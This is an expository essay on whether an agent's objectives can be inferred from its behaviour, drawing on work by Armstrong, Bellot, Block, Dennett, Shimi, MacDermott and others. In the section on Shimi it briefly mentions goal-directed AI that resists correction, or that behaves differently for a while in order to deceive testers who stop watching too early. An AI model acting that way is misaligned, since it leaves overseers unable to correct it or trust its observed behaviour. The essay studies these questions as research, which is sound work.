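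An observer can sometimes show that an agent isn't optimal for anything it cares about. If the agent picks cheese over a cracker, a cracker over a nut and a nut over cheese, all without hesitation, the only reward that fits its choices is a constant one, which values all three equally. But finding a reward that fits an agent's choices doesn't prove that the agent is good at pursuing its own objective.

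### Separating the planner from the reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, formalised this worry. They describe an agent by a reward $R$ and a *planner* $p$, a function that maps any reward to a policy. The planner contains all the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the policy $\pi = p(R)$. They prove that for every policy and every reward, some planner maps that reward to that policy. One such planner ignores its input and always returns the policy.

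The demonstrator on the cheese grid could therefore be any of the following, besides a competent seeker of cheese:

| What it wants | How it chooses |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | It makes the observed moves regardless |
| To make exactly the observed moves | It takes the move with the highest immediate reward |
| To avoid exactly those moves | It takes the move with the lowest immediate reward |
| To stay away from the cheese | It carries out the worst plan it can find |

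Adding more environments doesn't remove this ambiguity, because a planner can be as strange in the new environments as in the old ones. The ambiguity matters to anyone who wants to help the demonstrator, because a helper that accepted the last row of the table would carry it away from the cheese.

The obvious remedy is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a thing. They argue as follows:

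1. Any planner and reward that fit the policy can be used to compute it, by running the planner on the reward. The pair therefore can't be much simpler than the policy.
2. Each of the first three pairs in the table needs only the policy and a few lines of code, so all three are close to the minimum.
3. The last pair comes from the sensible one by reversing two signs, one in the reward and one in the planner, so it is about as simple as the sensible pair.

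They also conjecture that the sensible pair for human beings is much more complex than the minimum, because it has to specify which actions are mistakes and how large those mistakes are. In anchoring experiments, for instance, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of human planning would have to include such details.

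The conjecture is the weakest part of the argument. Human goals and biases may take a great deal of code to describe, but that matters only if a shorter program can produce the same behaviour. For a demonstrator that finds its way through every possible walled grid, the shortest program for the policy is probably a path search with a stored value for cheese. A planner that "makes the observed moves regardless" would have to contain that whole program, and would be slightly longer than the sensible pair.

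A small difference in length doesn't help much, however, because changing the programming language can easily reverse it. In any reasonable language, the pair with reversed signs differs from the sensible pair by only a few symbols. Simplicity may well rule out many wild explanations and still not distinguish an agent that seeks cheese from one that tries to avoid it and fails.

The same method could describe the history of the universe with no laws, only a very long list of initial conditions. That doesn't trouble physicists, so the argument may also seem to prove too much. But a physicist can test a proposed law by setting up new initial conditions. The corresponding test here would be to give the agent a new reward, leave its planner unchanged and see what it does. Watching from outside only shows what the planner does with the actual reward, and two planners that agree on that reward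 may disagree on every other one.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs "normative assumptions" that do not come from the observations. These are beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. In *Learning human preferences* (2020), an essay on what the result implies, Armstrong allows that preferences may still be knowable. In his optimistic scenario, an algorithm that assumes people are at least weakly rational would learn enough from a few labelled examples of biases to use everything people have written about their wishes. In his pessimistic scenario, preferences and biases share so much machinery in the brain that the examples don't generalise. He regards anchoring, for example, as formally very close to a matter of taste.

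With mild assumptions, we can infer a lot about the objective of an imitator of the cheese demonstrator. If an objective is a ranking of outcomes that the agent's choices serve, then an agent that always ends up at the cheese doesn't have avoiding cheese as its objective. A system that stores −1 for cheese and looks for the lowest number has the same objective as one that stores 1 and looks for the highest. This definition includes a modest normative assumption that agents have at least some ability to get what they want.

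Finer distinctions remain unresolved. We stipulated that the demonstrator goes horizontally first out of habit. An agent without the habit would make exactly the same moves on the open grid if it received a bonus of 0.001 for every horizontal move, because discounting makes earlier bonuses worth more and the bonus is too small to justify a detour. The examiner might try to tell the two apart by placing two cheeses one step away, with the horizontal one worth 0.0005 less. The agent with the bonus would still go horizontally, while an agent whose habit only breaks ties would not. But a slightly stronger habit, one that treats differences below 0.001 as ties, would also send the agent horizontally. Whether the preference for horizontal moves is a taste or a bias depends on where the examiner draws the line between reward and planner.

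### When the agent's beliefs are unknown

An agent's choices also depend on the effects it expects its actions to have. Suppose an examiner saw the planner that doesn't check for blocked cells get stuck at the wall. If the examiner assumed that the planner was optimal and accounted for walls, they would conclude that it prefers the cell beside the wall to the cheese.

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, isolate this problem by making favourable assumptions about nearly everything else. The observer knows what the agent is trying to maximise, and the agent maximises it perfectly according to its internal model of the world. This model is a mathematical description that matches the agent's behaviour and need not describe how the agent actually works. The agent is also *grounded*, meaning it has correct beliefs about the effects of all its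 decisions in the training environment.

In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1, to give as many patients as possible a good outcome. Blood pressure, which is either 0 or 1, also affects the outcome. There are five equally common types of patient, though nobody can tell which type a patient belongs to:

| Type | Natural blood pressure | Good outcome with treatment 0? | Good outcome with treatment 1? |
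| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | No | Yes |
| 2 | 0 | No | Yes |
| 3 | 0 | Yes | No |
| 4 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | 0 | No | No |

Treatment 1 works for 60% of patients and treatment 0 for 40%, so the AI chooses treatment 1. If the patients also take a drug that sets everyone's blood pressure to 1, nothing changes for types 1 and 4. For the other three types, the training data don't show what will happen, and the AI's internal model can fill the gap in different ways. In one model that Bellot and colleagues construct, treatment 1 works for 80% of patients with the drug and treatment 0 for 20%. In another, treatment 0 works for 80% and treatment 1 for 40%. Both models fit all the observations, but an AI with the first would keep prescribing treatment 1, while an AI with the second would switch to treatment 0.

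Their first theorem is about changes of this kind, which set some variable to a fixed value. After such a change, an observer can rule out a decision if and only if the best result it could have, given the data, is worse than the worst result that some other decision could have. In the example, the data show the results only for patients whose blood pressure was already 1. The remaining 60% could all do well or all do badly, so treatment 0 could succeed in anything from 20% to 80% of cases, and treatment 1 in anything from 40% to 100%. These ranges overlap, so the observer can't rule out either treatment.

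She could have if the new condition had been common in training. Suppose 90% of patients had naturally had a blood pressure of 1, and treatment 1 had worked for 80% of them and treatment 0 for 30%. The ranges would then be 72–82% for treatment 1 and 27–37% for treatment 0, so an AI that maximises good outcomes would certainly not choose treatment 0.

Further theorems in the paper show what else an observer can predict. Evidence that the agent is grounded in several environments narrows the ranges. If the agent learns only that something about blood pressure has changed, not how, the observer cannot rule out any decision, whatever the earlier data. Some predictions may become possible again if the agent also sees data on the new patients. An observer who sees only behaviour can put limits on how much harm the agent believes its decisions cause, but she can learn nothing useful about whether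 it believes they are fair, meaning that a patient would have fared equally well as a member of another group.

With an imitator, the observer doesn't know what the agent is trying to maximise either. Bellot and colleagues consider an AI that has learned to pursue a substitute for the intended outcome. If nothing is known about how the two are related, behaviour in training places no limit on what the AI will prefer under new conditions. Assuming a link between them restores some of the limit. Suppose the substitute has at least a 90% probability of being good when the intended outcome is good. In the blood pressure example, the AI's estimate of the success rate of treatment 1 could then be at most 64 percentage points below its estimate for treatment 0. The gap could be as large as 100 points with no assumption and 40 points with a known objective, and even a 40-point gap is enough to make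 the AI switch treatments.

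## Different mechanisms behind one policy

The table from the cheese example failed the wall test, but its maker can fix that by running the planner on every possible grid with walls, about five billion in all, and recording each response. Each response needs only three bits to encode one of four moves, or standing still when there is no way through, so the new table takes up about 1.9 gigabytes and fits on a phone. An agent using the table goes round every wall that the planner goes round. If the picture can also show that the cheese has gone bad, the maker can double the table so that the agent avoids bad cheese too.

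A lookup table can match the outputs of any planner with bounded inputs. If the planner takes an input $x$ from a finite set $X$ and produces the output $f(x)$, the table lists every pair $(x, f(x))$ and contains none of the planner's stored values or search steps. If the planner remembers its last $L$ inputs, the table needs a row for each sequence of that length. The table is also a crude reactive rule, with one "if this, then that" per row, and its maker can often shorten it by merging rows that share a feature and a move. An examiner who only compares inputs with outputs cannot distinguish the planner from the full table or the shortened one, because all three produce the same outputs.

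### Block's conversation machine

Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) uses such a table to argue against the view that intelligence is simply the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says. In his example, a judge and a machine hold a typed conversation for one hour. A large team of programmers has already listed every conversation of that length in which one party's replies are all sensible, and has kept those replies consistent by writing them as Block's imaginary Aunt Bertha might. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the second sentence of that conversation. After the judge's next sentence, the machine looks for conversations that begin with all three sentences so far, and so on.

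The machine's replies are sensible whatever the judge types, yet according to Block "the machine has the intelligence of a toaster". All the cleverness came from the programmers. Block extends the example from conversation to behaviour in general. Senses with limited resolution can deliver only a finite number of different stimulus sequences in a finite time, so programmers could in principle list a robot's response to each one.

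The question about objectives doesn't depend on whether Block is right that the machine has the intelligence of a toaster. Suppose Aunt Bertha wants to end the conversation early and go home. Her replies serve that objective, and the machine gives the same replies. But the machine stores only her sentences, and nothing in it ranks going home above staying.

A blog post, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness*, makes a similar point with automata, simple machines that read a string of symbols and accept or reject it. A deterministic automaton has exactly one next state for each symbol. A nondeterministic one may have several, and it accepts the string if any possible path ends in an accepting state. A nondeterministic automaton with 11 states can accept just the strings of 0s and 1s whose tenth symbol from the end is a 1, because a new path can branch off at every 1 and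 count the nine symbols after it. A deterministic automaton needs $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ states for the same task, because it has to keep track of the last ten symbols. Since every nondeterministic automaton has a deterministic equivalent, nobody can tell which kind a machine is from the strings it accepts.

The post therefore separates two senses of "nondeterministic". A machine is *behaviourally* nondeterministic to the extent that a nondeterministic description of its inputs and outputs is simpler, and *mechanistically* nondeterministic if its internal transitions are nondeterministic. The machine with 1,024 states is nondeterministic only in the behavioural sense. Similarly, an agent is behaviourally goal-directed if a goal predicts its actions better than other explanations do, and mechanistically goal-directed if it separates into a goal and a process that optimises for it. The 1.9-gigabyte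 table is goal-directed only in the behavioural sense.

A commenter on the post objects to another of its examples, a maze-solver that might use either good heuristics or a systematic search. The commenter argues that two such programs would behave alike only in the mazes used for training and testing. That is probably true of most pairs of systems that people build, but the 1.9-gigabyte table matches the planner on every five-by-five grid.

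A policy therefore does not entail a mechanism. An engineer can still tell the mechanisms apart by opening the two boxes and finding gigabytes of moves in one and a short program in the other. One mechanism may also be more likely than the other. Block considers the objection that human beings might work like the conversation machine, and replies that psychological experiments on how people process information provide overwhelming evidence against this.

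### The reply from size

One objection to Block's machine is that nobody could build it. Block supposes that there are $10^{15}$ meaningful sentences of 20 words and that an hour's conversation contains 100 of them, which makes $10^{1500}$ possible conversations. Storing them as a branching tree, with a single reply to each of the judge's remarks, takes far less space, but if the judge types half of the sentences, the tree still needs about $10^{750}$ branches. Block answers that the machine only has to be logically possible, because the view under attack is about what intelligence means. That answer is adequate for Block's purpose, but an examiner testing an actual machine can use its size as evidence about what it contains.

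Chess is a good test case. It has between $10^{44}$ and $10^{45}$ legal positions. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took 530 million positions from ten million human games and used Stockfish 16, then the strongest chess engine, to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move. Stockfish makes such estimates by searching through possible continuations. The researchers then trained a 270-million-parameter network to predict these 15.3 billion estimates. To play, the program uses the network to score each legal move and makes the move with the highest score, without searching ahead.

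| | Network | Stockfish, 50 ms per move |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Puzzles solved | 95.4% | 99.8% |
| Rating against other programs | 2299 | 2713 |

Against human players in fast games, the network reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level.

If each parameter takes 32 bits, the network holds fewer than nine billion bits. Even at one bit per position, a table of that size would cover less than one legal position in $10^{34}$. Most legal positions never arise in sensible play, so a fairer comparison uses the puzzles. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions had appeared in the training data, so recall could account for at most that share of the puzzles, but the network solved 95.4%.

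*Ruling Out Lookup Tables*, another blog post, points out that a table keeps growing with the number of entries even under the most efficient encoding, while a program that computes the answers need not grow. The cheese planner, for example, is the same short program on a grid of any size.

But a system too small to be a table can still store no objective, as with the cheese rule. A chess network might contain thousands of learned patterns about pins, exposed kings and advanced pawns, which together approximate Stockfish's judgement without any stored preference for checkmate. Block mentions a hybrid of this sort, which would combine a modest number of stored conversations with tricks from programs like Joseph Weizenbaum's imitation psychiatrist. That program fooled people in short conversations by responding to key words.

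The chess network is also an awkward example of an imitator that might represent its demonstrator's objective, because its designers trained it to output numbers that rank moves. Ruoss and colleagues trained other versions by behavioural cloning, on Stockfish's best move alone. Their training data contain no such numbers, so any ranking of outcomes would have to develop inside the network.

Later in 2024, *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* presented a network of similar size, optimised for playing strength. In one position, the network pushes a pawn to trap White's rook. When a single white pawn is removed so that the trap no longer works, it no longer chooses that push. In another position, it finds a long king march that the grandmaster Nigel Short once played. A sufficiently good set of patterns for evaluating positions would select these moves too, even though they look planned.

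### Timing, errors and training history

An examiner can also time the box. The cheese planner searches outwards from the agent, so it takes longer when the cheese is far away, whereas a table can find any row equally quickly. A delay that grows with the length of the path is evidence of a search, but not conclusive evidence, because a table's maker can add delays. Many networks give no such evidence. Ruoss and colleagues' network, for example, passes every position through the same 16 layers, however hard the position is. But 16 layers allow only a short chain of successive steps, so the network can't be working through continuations one after another as Stockfish does.

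Errors can be more informative than correct moves. A table with one wrong row makes a wrong move in only one situation. A planner that stops searching after eight steps fails on every longer detour, and a planner with a wrong stored value makes mistakes wherever that value matters. So when a box's mistakes depend on the length of the path, a planner with a limited search is a natural explanation. A table would make the same mistakes only if its maker had copied them from such a planner.

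That exception is the normal case for an imitator, because imitators learn by copying. If the demonstrator is a planner with a limited search, a good enough imitator will reproduce the planner's mistakes whatever mechanism it uses. The examiner therefore learns more from mistakes that only the imitator makes.

Copying also weakens the most natural argument for a stored objective, that such well-aimed behaviour could hardly be an accident, because the demonstrator's objective already explains the behaviour. Block describes a man called Jones who plays two grandmasters at once by repeating each one's moves against the other. Jones plays brilliantly on both boards, but none of the ideas are his. The chess network does more than repeat moves, since it plays well in positions that Stockfish never scored for it. Even so, its moves tend to win because Stockfish's moves do, whether or not the network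 represents winning.

The details of training are more useful. They show how many situations an imitator saw, how much it could store and which shortcuts would have fitted the data. In the goal misgeneralisation experiment, for instance, the cheese was in the corner of the training mazes, and anyone who knew this could have predicted that the agents might learn to go to the corner. That shortcut would have failed in training if the cheese had been placed at random.

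But no one can yet tell from a network's training history which of the remaining mechanisms it has learned. Levine (2026) writes in *Math for AI safety* that a theory able to predict an agent's effective goals from its training would be an important advance.

### Does generality force structure?

*Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* asks whether a system that performs well in enough different situations must have three internal parts: a model of the world, a planning module, and a representation of its values. To exclude lookup tables, the post suggests limiting the length of a policy's description. But one of its examples is a reason for caution. In a maze without loops, keeping to the left wall always leads to the exit. This policy takes one line to describe and solves infinitely many mazes, but it has none of the three parts.

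A wider range of tasks might defeat such tricks, but the post does not prove this and describes the idea as not yet precise enough to count as a conjecture. *robust finite policies are nontrivially structured* models policies as deterministic automata and proves a more limited result, that policies meeting certain robustness criteria must share a structural feature.

For world models there is a stronger theorem, by Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*. It has these assumptions:

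- The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. The agent can get from any state to any other, and the chances of moving between states don't change over time.
- The agent observes the state fully, and its policy is deterministic.
- The agent receives a goal as an input. A goal is a sequence of up to $n$ subgoals, such as "reach this cell eventually" or "be in this cell on the next step", or a choice between several such sequences.
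- For every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance.

Let $P$ be the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The theorem is that the agent's policy determines an estimate $\hat P$ with

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For example, on an icy version of the grid, a move to the right might succeed 80% of the time and otherwise leave the agent where it is. If the agent can handle sequences of 101 subgoals with $\delta = 0.1$, the estimate of that probability is within about six percentage points of the true value. With 10,001 subgoals, it is within 0.6 points.

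The proof finds the probability that the icy move succeeds by offering the agent a choice, much as the examiner measured the value of a cracker. The agent can meet its goal by starting with action A and then having the icy move succeed at most $k$ times in 100 attempts, or by starting with action B and having it succeed more than $k$ times. A competent agent starts with B when $k$ is small and with A when $k$ is large. It switches near $k = 80$, which gives the probability of 80%.

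Agents whose goals all concern the next step are an exception. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent's policy may reveal nothing about these probabilities. They also tried the method on trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's last assumption, but the extracted model's average error was still low. It fell roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

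Later work relaxes the theorem's assumptions. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends it to agents that choose randomly and can't fully observe the state, provided $\delta$ is below one half. Otherwise the agent could toss a coin whenever it chose between A and B, and its choices would reveal nothing. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, requires competence only on average, rather than at every goal.

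The theorem is about the policy that "contains" the world model, so it applies equally to a table of the agent's responses. If someone recorded the agent's response to every goal and history used in the extraction, the same procedure would extract the same world model from the recording. Richens and colleagues say that they prove the model is encoded in the policy, not that the agent uses it, for example to plan.

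*Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) quantifies this kind of content. If someone initially knows nothing about an environment with $n$ states and $m$ actions, learning the optimal policy for a fixed reward gives them $n \log_2 m$ bits of information about the environment. With 25 cells and four moves, that is 50 bits, exactly the size of a table that lists a two-bit move for each cell.

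Cifuentes points out that the theorem holds even in an environment where every state looks the same to the agent. Once the agent has chosen between A and B, wandering at random is optimal for these goals because there is no time limit. The agent only needs to know which option to choose at the start.

### Is there a theorem for objectives?

The agents in these theorems receive their goals from outside. If someone asks for cheese and then for a cracker, the agent has to respond differently, so the request must change something inside it. An imitator of the cheese demonstrator receives no request, so if it represents the objective, it must have learned to do so from the demonstrator's moves.

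Richens and colleagues describe their result as completing a set of three. Planning derives a policy from an environment and a goal, inverse reinforcement learning derives the goal from the environment and the policy, and their method derives the environment from the policy and the goal. The closest counterpart for objectives is therefore Amin and Singh's inverse reinforcement learning procedure. It requires optimal choices, not just competent ones, and a lookup table can also pass it.

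One of Nayebi's theorems comes closer to describing the system's internals. It concerns memory, defined as whatever in the agent's past affects its choices. Suppose two pasts end in the same observation but call for opposite bets. After one, betting on "left" wins 90% of the time, and after the other, betting on "right" does. An agent whose memory doesn't distinguish the two pasts must bet the same way after both, so if they are equally common it wins only half the time. The memory of an agent that does nearly as well as possible must therefore distinguish them. Nayebi extends this to hidden conditions that vary between occasions. If a condition reverses the best bet, the agent's memory has to track it.

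The same reasoning applies to a demonstrator whose objective varies. Suppose it wants cheese on some days and a cracker on others, and its first few moves show which. If an imitator sees those moves and then has to continue from a position that occurs on both kinds of day, it must keep some state that differs between the two. That state tracks the demonstrator's objective and affects what the imitator does. It need not be a ranking, because a single bit could switch between a rule for reaching cheese and a rule for reaching crackers.

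With more foods, the switch becomes harder to distinguish from a stored objective. Ten foods can be ranked in 3,628,800 ways. If the demonstrator's ranking changes daily and the imitator has to choose correctly between any two foods, its memory must distinguish all of these rankings. It could do this by keeping a complete record of the demonstrator's earlier moves and looking up the response, as Block's machine does, which is consistent with Nayebi's theorem. But if the memory keeps only the distinctions the choices require, it must have exactly one state for each ranking, and because the imitator uses that state to choose, the state would meet the definition of a represented objective.

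The argument needs both a varying objective and a limit on memory. If the demonstrator's objective never changes, the imitator's memory never has to depend on it, and as Nayebi notes, no theorem can show that an agent must make distinctions that its goals never test. Either design or training can therefore leave a constant objective implicit in the imitator's rules. The cheese demonstrator has a constant objective, and so does Stockfish, which always tries to win.

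## Whether anything further is left to find: the intentional stance and its critics

Suppose an imitator reaches the cheese in every grid, goes round every wall, and leaves the cheese alone once it has gone bad. Even if the objective is only implicit in its rules, it isn't obvious what the imitator lacks. The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the best-known argument that it lacks nothing.

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, describes three ways to predict what a thing will do. From the *physical stance*, one predicts its behaviour from what it is made of and the laws of physics. From the *design stance*, one assumes that it will do what its designer meant it to do, which is how people predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. From the *intentional stance*, one treats it as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given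 its situation, and predicts that it will act to get what it wants.

Dennett holds that a true believer is simply "a system whose behavior is reliably predictable via the intentional strategy". On this view, wanting cheese is just being best predicted as wanting cheese, so behaviourally equivalent imitators have the same goals. Either the planner and the 1.9-gigabyte table that copies it on every walled grid both want the cheese, or neither does.

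Dennett attributes beliefs and desires to a system only when doing so helps predict its behaviour. This excludes a lectern, even though it behaves exactly like an agent that believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, because everyone already knew that it would stay put. The grid rule is closer to the borderline. On the open grid, "it wants the cheese" predicts where the box will go, but so does "it compares columns, then rows". Describing the goal becomes more useful when there are walls, because one short sentence about reaching the cheese still covers five billion grids.

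Another worry is that goals would then depend on how clever the observer is. Martians with perfect physics could predict people atom by atom and would not need the intentional stance. Dennett answers that they would miss something real. A stockbroker can order 500 shares of General Motors with indefinitely many different finger movements, all with the same effect on the market, and a Martian who tracks only the fingers doesn't see what those movements have in common. Whether the stance works is an objective fact, even though observers can choose not to adopt it.

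### When a pattern is real

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) makes this more precise with a test based on data compression. A complete list of the dots in a picture of 900 dots, each black or white, takes 900 bits. If the picture shows five black bars with a few wrong dots, describing the bars and listing the exceptions takes far fewer. According to Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the complete list, whether or not anyone has thought of that description.

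The same test applies to the cheese grid. A list of the box's 600 moves takes 1,200 bits, at two bits per move. The phrase "shortest path to the cheese, horizontal moves first" takes about 400 bits as ordinary computer text, assuming the reader knows English. If an imitator departs from this rule in 30 situations, each exception takes ten bits to identify the situation and two to give the move. The total is about 770 bits, so the pattern is real despite the errors. With 70 exceptions, this particular description would be no shorter than the list.

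Predicting a system's behaviour from its goals can take far less calculation than predicting it from its parts. In the Game of Life, cells in a grid switch on and off according to one simple rule, and someone could in principle build a chess computer out of them. An observer could predict the computer's next move by calculating the states of trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of generations, but it would be much easier to assume that it will choose the best move and work out which move that is.

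Dennett contrasts this view with that of Jerry Fodor, whom he calls an "industrial-strength" realist. For Fodor, beliefs and desires are real only if the brain contains structures that correspond to them, written in a "language of thought". Dennett replies with an example of two computer programs that draw bars. One prints clean bars and adds noise. The other scatters dots around five centres and then repeatedly sharpens the contrast, so it never contains clean bars. A careful viewer can tell the results apart, because the second program often puts an edge slightly out of place, but describing both pictures as five bars can still be reasonable.

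So Dennett doesn't deny that an examiner who opens two boxes may find different mechanisms. In 1981 he even expected some version of the language of thought to prove correct. But he treats that hypothesis as a separate empirical claim, and holds that people would still have beliefs and desires if it turned out to be false.

Dennett's more radical claim is that when two interpretations of a person conflict, there may be no deeper fact about which one describes her real desires. In his example, Brown and Jones both predict Ella's behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires to her. Their accounts differ, and so do some of their predictions, but each is right often enough to get rich by betting. Jones sometimes counts as noise what Brown counts as Ella's reasons. Dennett holds that there may be no deeper fact even if the two disagree about something as grave as whether she will kill herself.

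### Shimi's behavioural account

Adam Shimi defends a related view of AI systems in the blog post *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux*. People worry about goal-directed AI because of what it might do, such as resist correction. Shimi therefore wants to understand the range of behaviours that goal-directed systems show. He points out that even someone who defines goal-directedness by internal structure would choose a structure that makes systems behave in certain ways.

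Shimi follows Dennett in attributing beliefs and desires on the basis of behaviour and circumstances, so his view is not behaviourism, which holds that science should do without mental states. He also thinks that checking whether a system is goal-directed will probably require knowledge of its internals, since there may be no other practical way to find out what it will do.

A commenter objects that a goal-directed system could temporarily behave in any way it is physically able to, for instance to deceive. Shimi answers that the system must eventually act towards its goal to achieve it. This answer defends the definition, because the whole policy includes the eventual behaviour. It doesn't help a tester who stops observing before then, and Shimi says he isn't sure anyone can detect deception.

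Other critics cited Armstrong and Mindermann's result that any policy fits any reward, given a strange enough planner. Shimi replied that the intentional stance already includes strong normative assumptions, because it treats the system as rational. This is a fair answer, but it means behaviour alone does not determine the goal.

Shimi had earlier made a weaker argument, that since safety depends only on behaviour, goal-directedness should too. But a policy specifies only how a system responds to inputs, not how it will change when developers modify it, as they often do. Suppose the demonstrator starts to avoid cheese, and a developer updates two behaviourally equivalent boxes with ten examples of this. A planner that learns by adjusting its stored value may now avoid cheese in every grid, while a table that learns by overwriting rows will avoid it only in the ten grids it was shown. Knowing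 which box was which would therefore have mattered for safety even before the update, when their policies were the same.

### Goal-directedness as a number

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns Dennett's idea into a measure called *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG. By this measure, a system is goal-directed towards a utility function $U$, which assigns numbers to outcomes, to the extent that we can predict its decisions by supposing that it optimises $U$.

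Agents can be good or bad at getting what they want, so the method needs a prediction for each level of skill. For every average utility that an agent could achieve, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random policy that achieves it. Entropy is a measure of randomness, and choosing the most random policy avoids building in any assumptions beyond the level of success. These policies form a set $\Pi_U$. The score of an observed policy $\pi$ is

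$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi' \in \Pi_U} \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log \pi'(D \mid \mathrm{Pa}_D) - \log \frac{1}{|\mathrm{dom}(D)|}\right)\right]$$

Here $D$ runs over the agent's decisions, $\mathrm{Pa}_D$ is the information that each decision depends on, and $|\mathrm{dom}(D)|$ is the number of options. The first logarithm measures how well the model policy $\pi'$ predicts the agent, and the second measures how well blind guessing would. The score is the best model's advantage over guessing.

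In their example, a mouse has cheese either to its left or to its right and makes one move. It goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best model in the set also goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8, and with natural logarithms the score is

$$0.8 \ln\frac{0.8}{0.5} + 0.2 \ln\frac{0.2}{0.5} \approx 0.19$$

A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, the maximum for a choice between two options, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the set of models includes agents that do as badly as possible. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give such agents a negative score instead.

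The measure depends only on the policy, the environment and the utility function, so behaviourally equivalent imitators always get the same score. The demonstrator, which habitually moves horizontally first, scores higher when the utility function also rewards that habit. For example, if the cheese is diagonally next to the agent and the agent has two moves, two of the 16 possible sequences end at the cheese. If the utility function rewards only ending at the cheese, the best model picks between those two evenly, and the demonstrator scores $\ln 8 \approx 2.08$. If the function also gives a small reward for passing through the cell horizontally beside the agent, only the horizontal-first route is best, and the score rises to $\ln 16 \approx 2.77$.

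When the utility function is unknown, MEG takes the highest score over all the candidates. It would therefore count the habit as part of what the demonstrator wants, although we stipulated that it isn't. MacDermott and colleagues found a similar effect in a gridworld with a cliff. As they enlarged the goal region, the score for the true reward fell because more policies could do well on it. The score for an unknown utility function stayed high because the agent always went to the nearest goal squares, as if it wanted only those.

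One of their theorems shows another limit. If an agent can affect an outcome only through an intermediate state, it scores at least as high for that state as for the outcome. A mouse that wants cheese only to stop being hungry can therefore look at least as goal-directed towards the cheese as towards being full.

The choice of variables matters even more. Any deterministic policy gets the maximum score for the utility function "make exactly these moves", so the measure is informative only if one excludes the agent's own actions from the variables it might care about. Leaving out a variable the agent does care about may make the score misleadingly low. MacDermott and colleagues therefore describe MEG as a measure of the evidence that a set of variables provides, and say that a lack of evidence need not mean a lack of goals.

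### Is goal-directedness in the eye of the beholder?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively, whether from behaviour or internal states. They first consider the mouse in a grid with no cheese. Every strategy for getting cheese is then equally good, so wandering at random is indistinguishable from looking for cheese. They conclude that, under the behavioural definition, every agent is goal-directed towards anything it can't influence.

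The formula gives a different result. If nothing the mouse does affects its utility, the only model in the set is random movement, which does no better than guessing, so every policy scores 0. MacDermott and colleagues prove this in general. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that 0 is then also the highest possible score, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed. That is true, but only because the formula assigns no goal-directedness to any of them.

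The example does show that a mouse can want cheese where there is none, and that its moves may then give no sign of it. An examiner can deal with this by adding cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard also imagine a stone that craves cheese but can't move, so adding cheese would not reveal its craving. They mention a proposal to estimate an agent's abilities first and then measure how much of them it devotes to a goal, but this would not work for the stone because it has no abilities.

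Another problem is how finely to describe a goal. Does the mouse want this piece of cheese, or any cheese? Would cream cheese do? Would it still come if it could eat the cheese only later? We can always add another condition to the description and ask whether the mouse wants that too. Experiments could answer each of these questions, at least in principle. But there is no sharp answer to whether a mouse that takes cheddar and refuses cream cheese "wants cheese", because the phrase is vague.

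A second mouse creates a different difficulty. If each mouse chooses its move based on what the other will do, the simple causal model behind MEG no longer applies. Methods from game theory can handle such cases, but the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This seriously limits measurement in practice, but it isn't evidence that the mice have no definite goals. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves say that absence of measurement is not evidence of absence.

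They raise two conceptual objections to internal measurements. One is *multiple realisability*, the idea that different systems, or even different parts of one system, may pursue the same goal through different mechanisms. The other is *externalism*, the view that what a mental state is about depends partly on the world outside. For example, a mouse might search for cheese while being aware only of looking for something yellow, and an astronaut travelling to the Evening Star is travelling to Venus even if she doesn't know that they are the same planet.

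Rajcic and Søgaard also trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two artificial tasks. Each task was to separate points drawn from two bell-shaped distributions, whose positions and spreads differed between the tasks. They then trained further classifiers, linear and non-linear, to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. Once they had enough networks for reliable statistics, both kinds of classifier did no better than chance. They allow that the classifiers may have been unsuitable, but argue that there is a deeper reason: "Goals are not directly encoded."

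The experiment can't support so strong a conclusion. A network's weights determine its outputs. If the two tasks ever require different answers, the weights contain the information about which task the network learned, and one could extract it by running the network on inputs where the answers differ. Raw weights are also awkward to compare between networks. In a network with ten hidden units, reordering the units gives 3,628,800 arrangements of the weights that all compute the same function. Researchers who use probes usually avoid this problem by training a probe on one network's activity in many situations, rather than on the weights of many networks.

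And the "goals" in the experiment are only the tasks the networks were trained on. A network that sorts points into two groups doesn't act on an environment and doesn't need to rank outcomes. The result shows that a probe built for one network may fail on another, but it gives little evidence about whether an imitator that navigates an environment has a stored objective.

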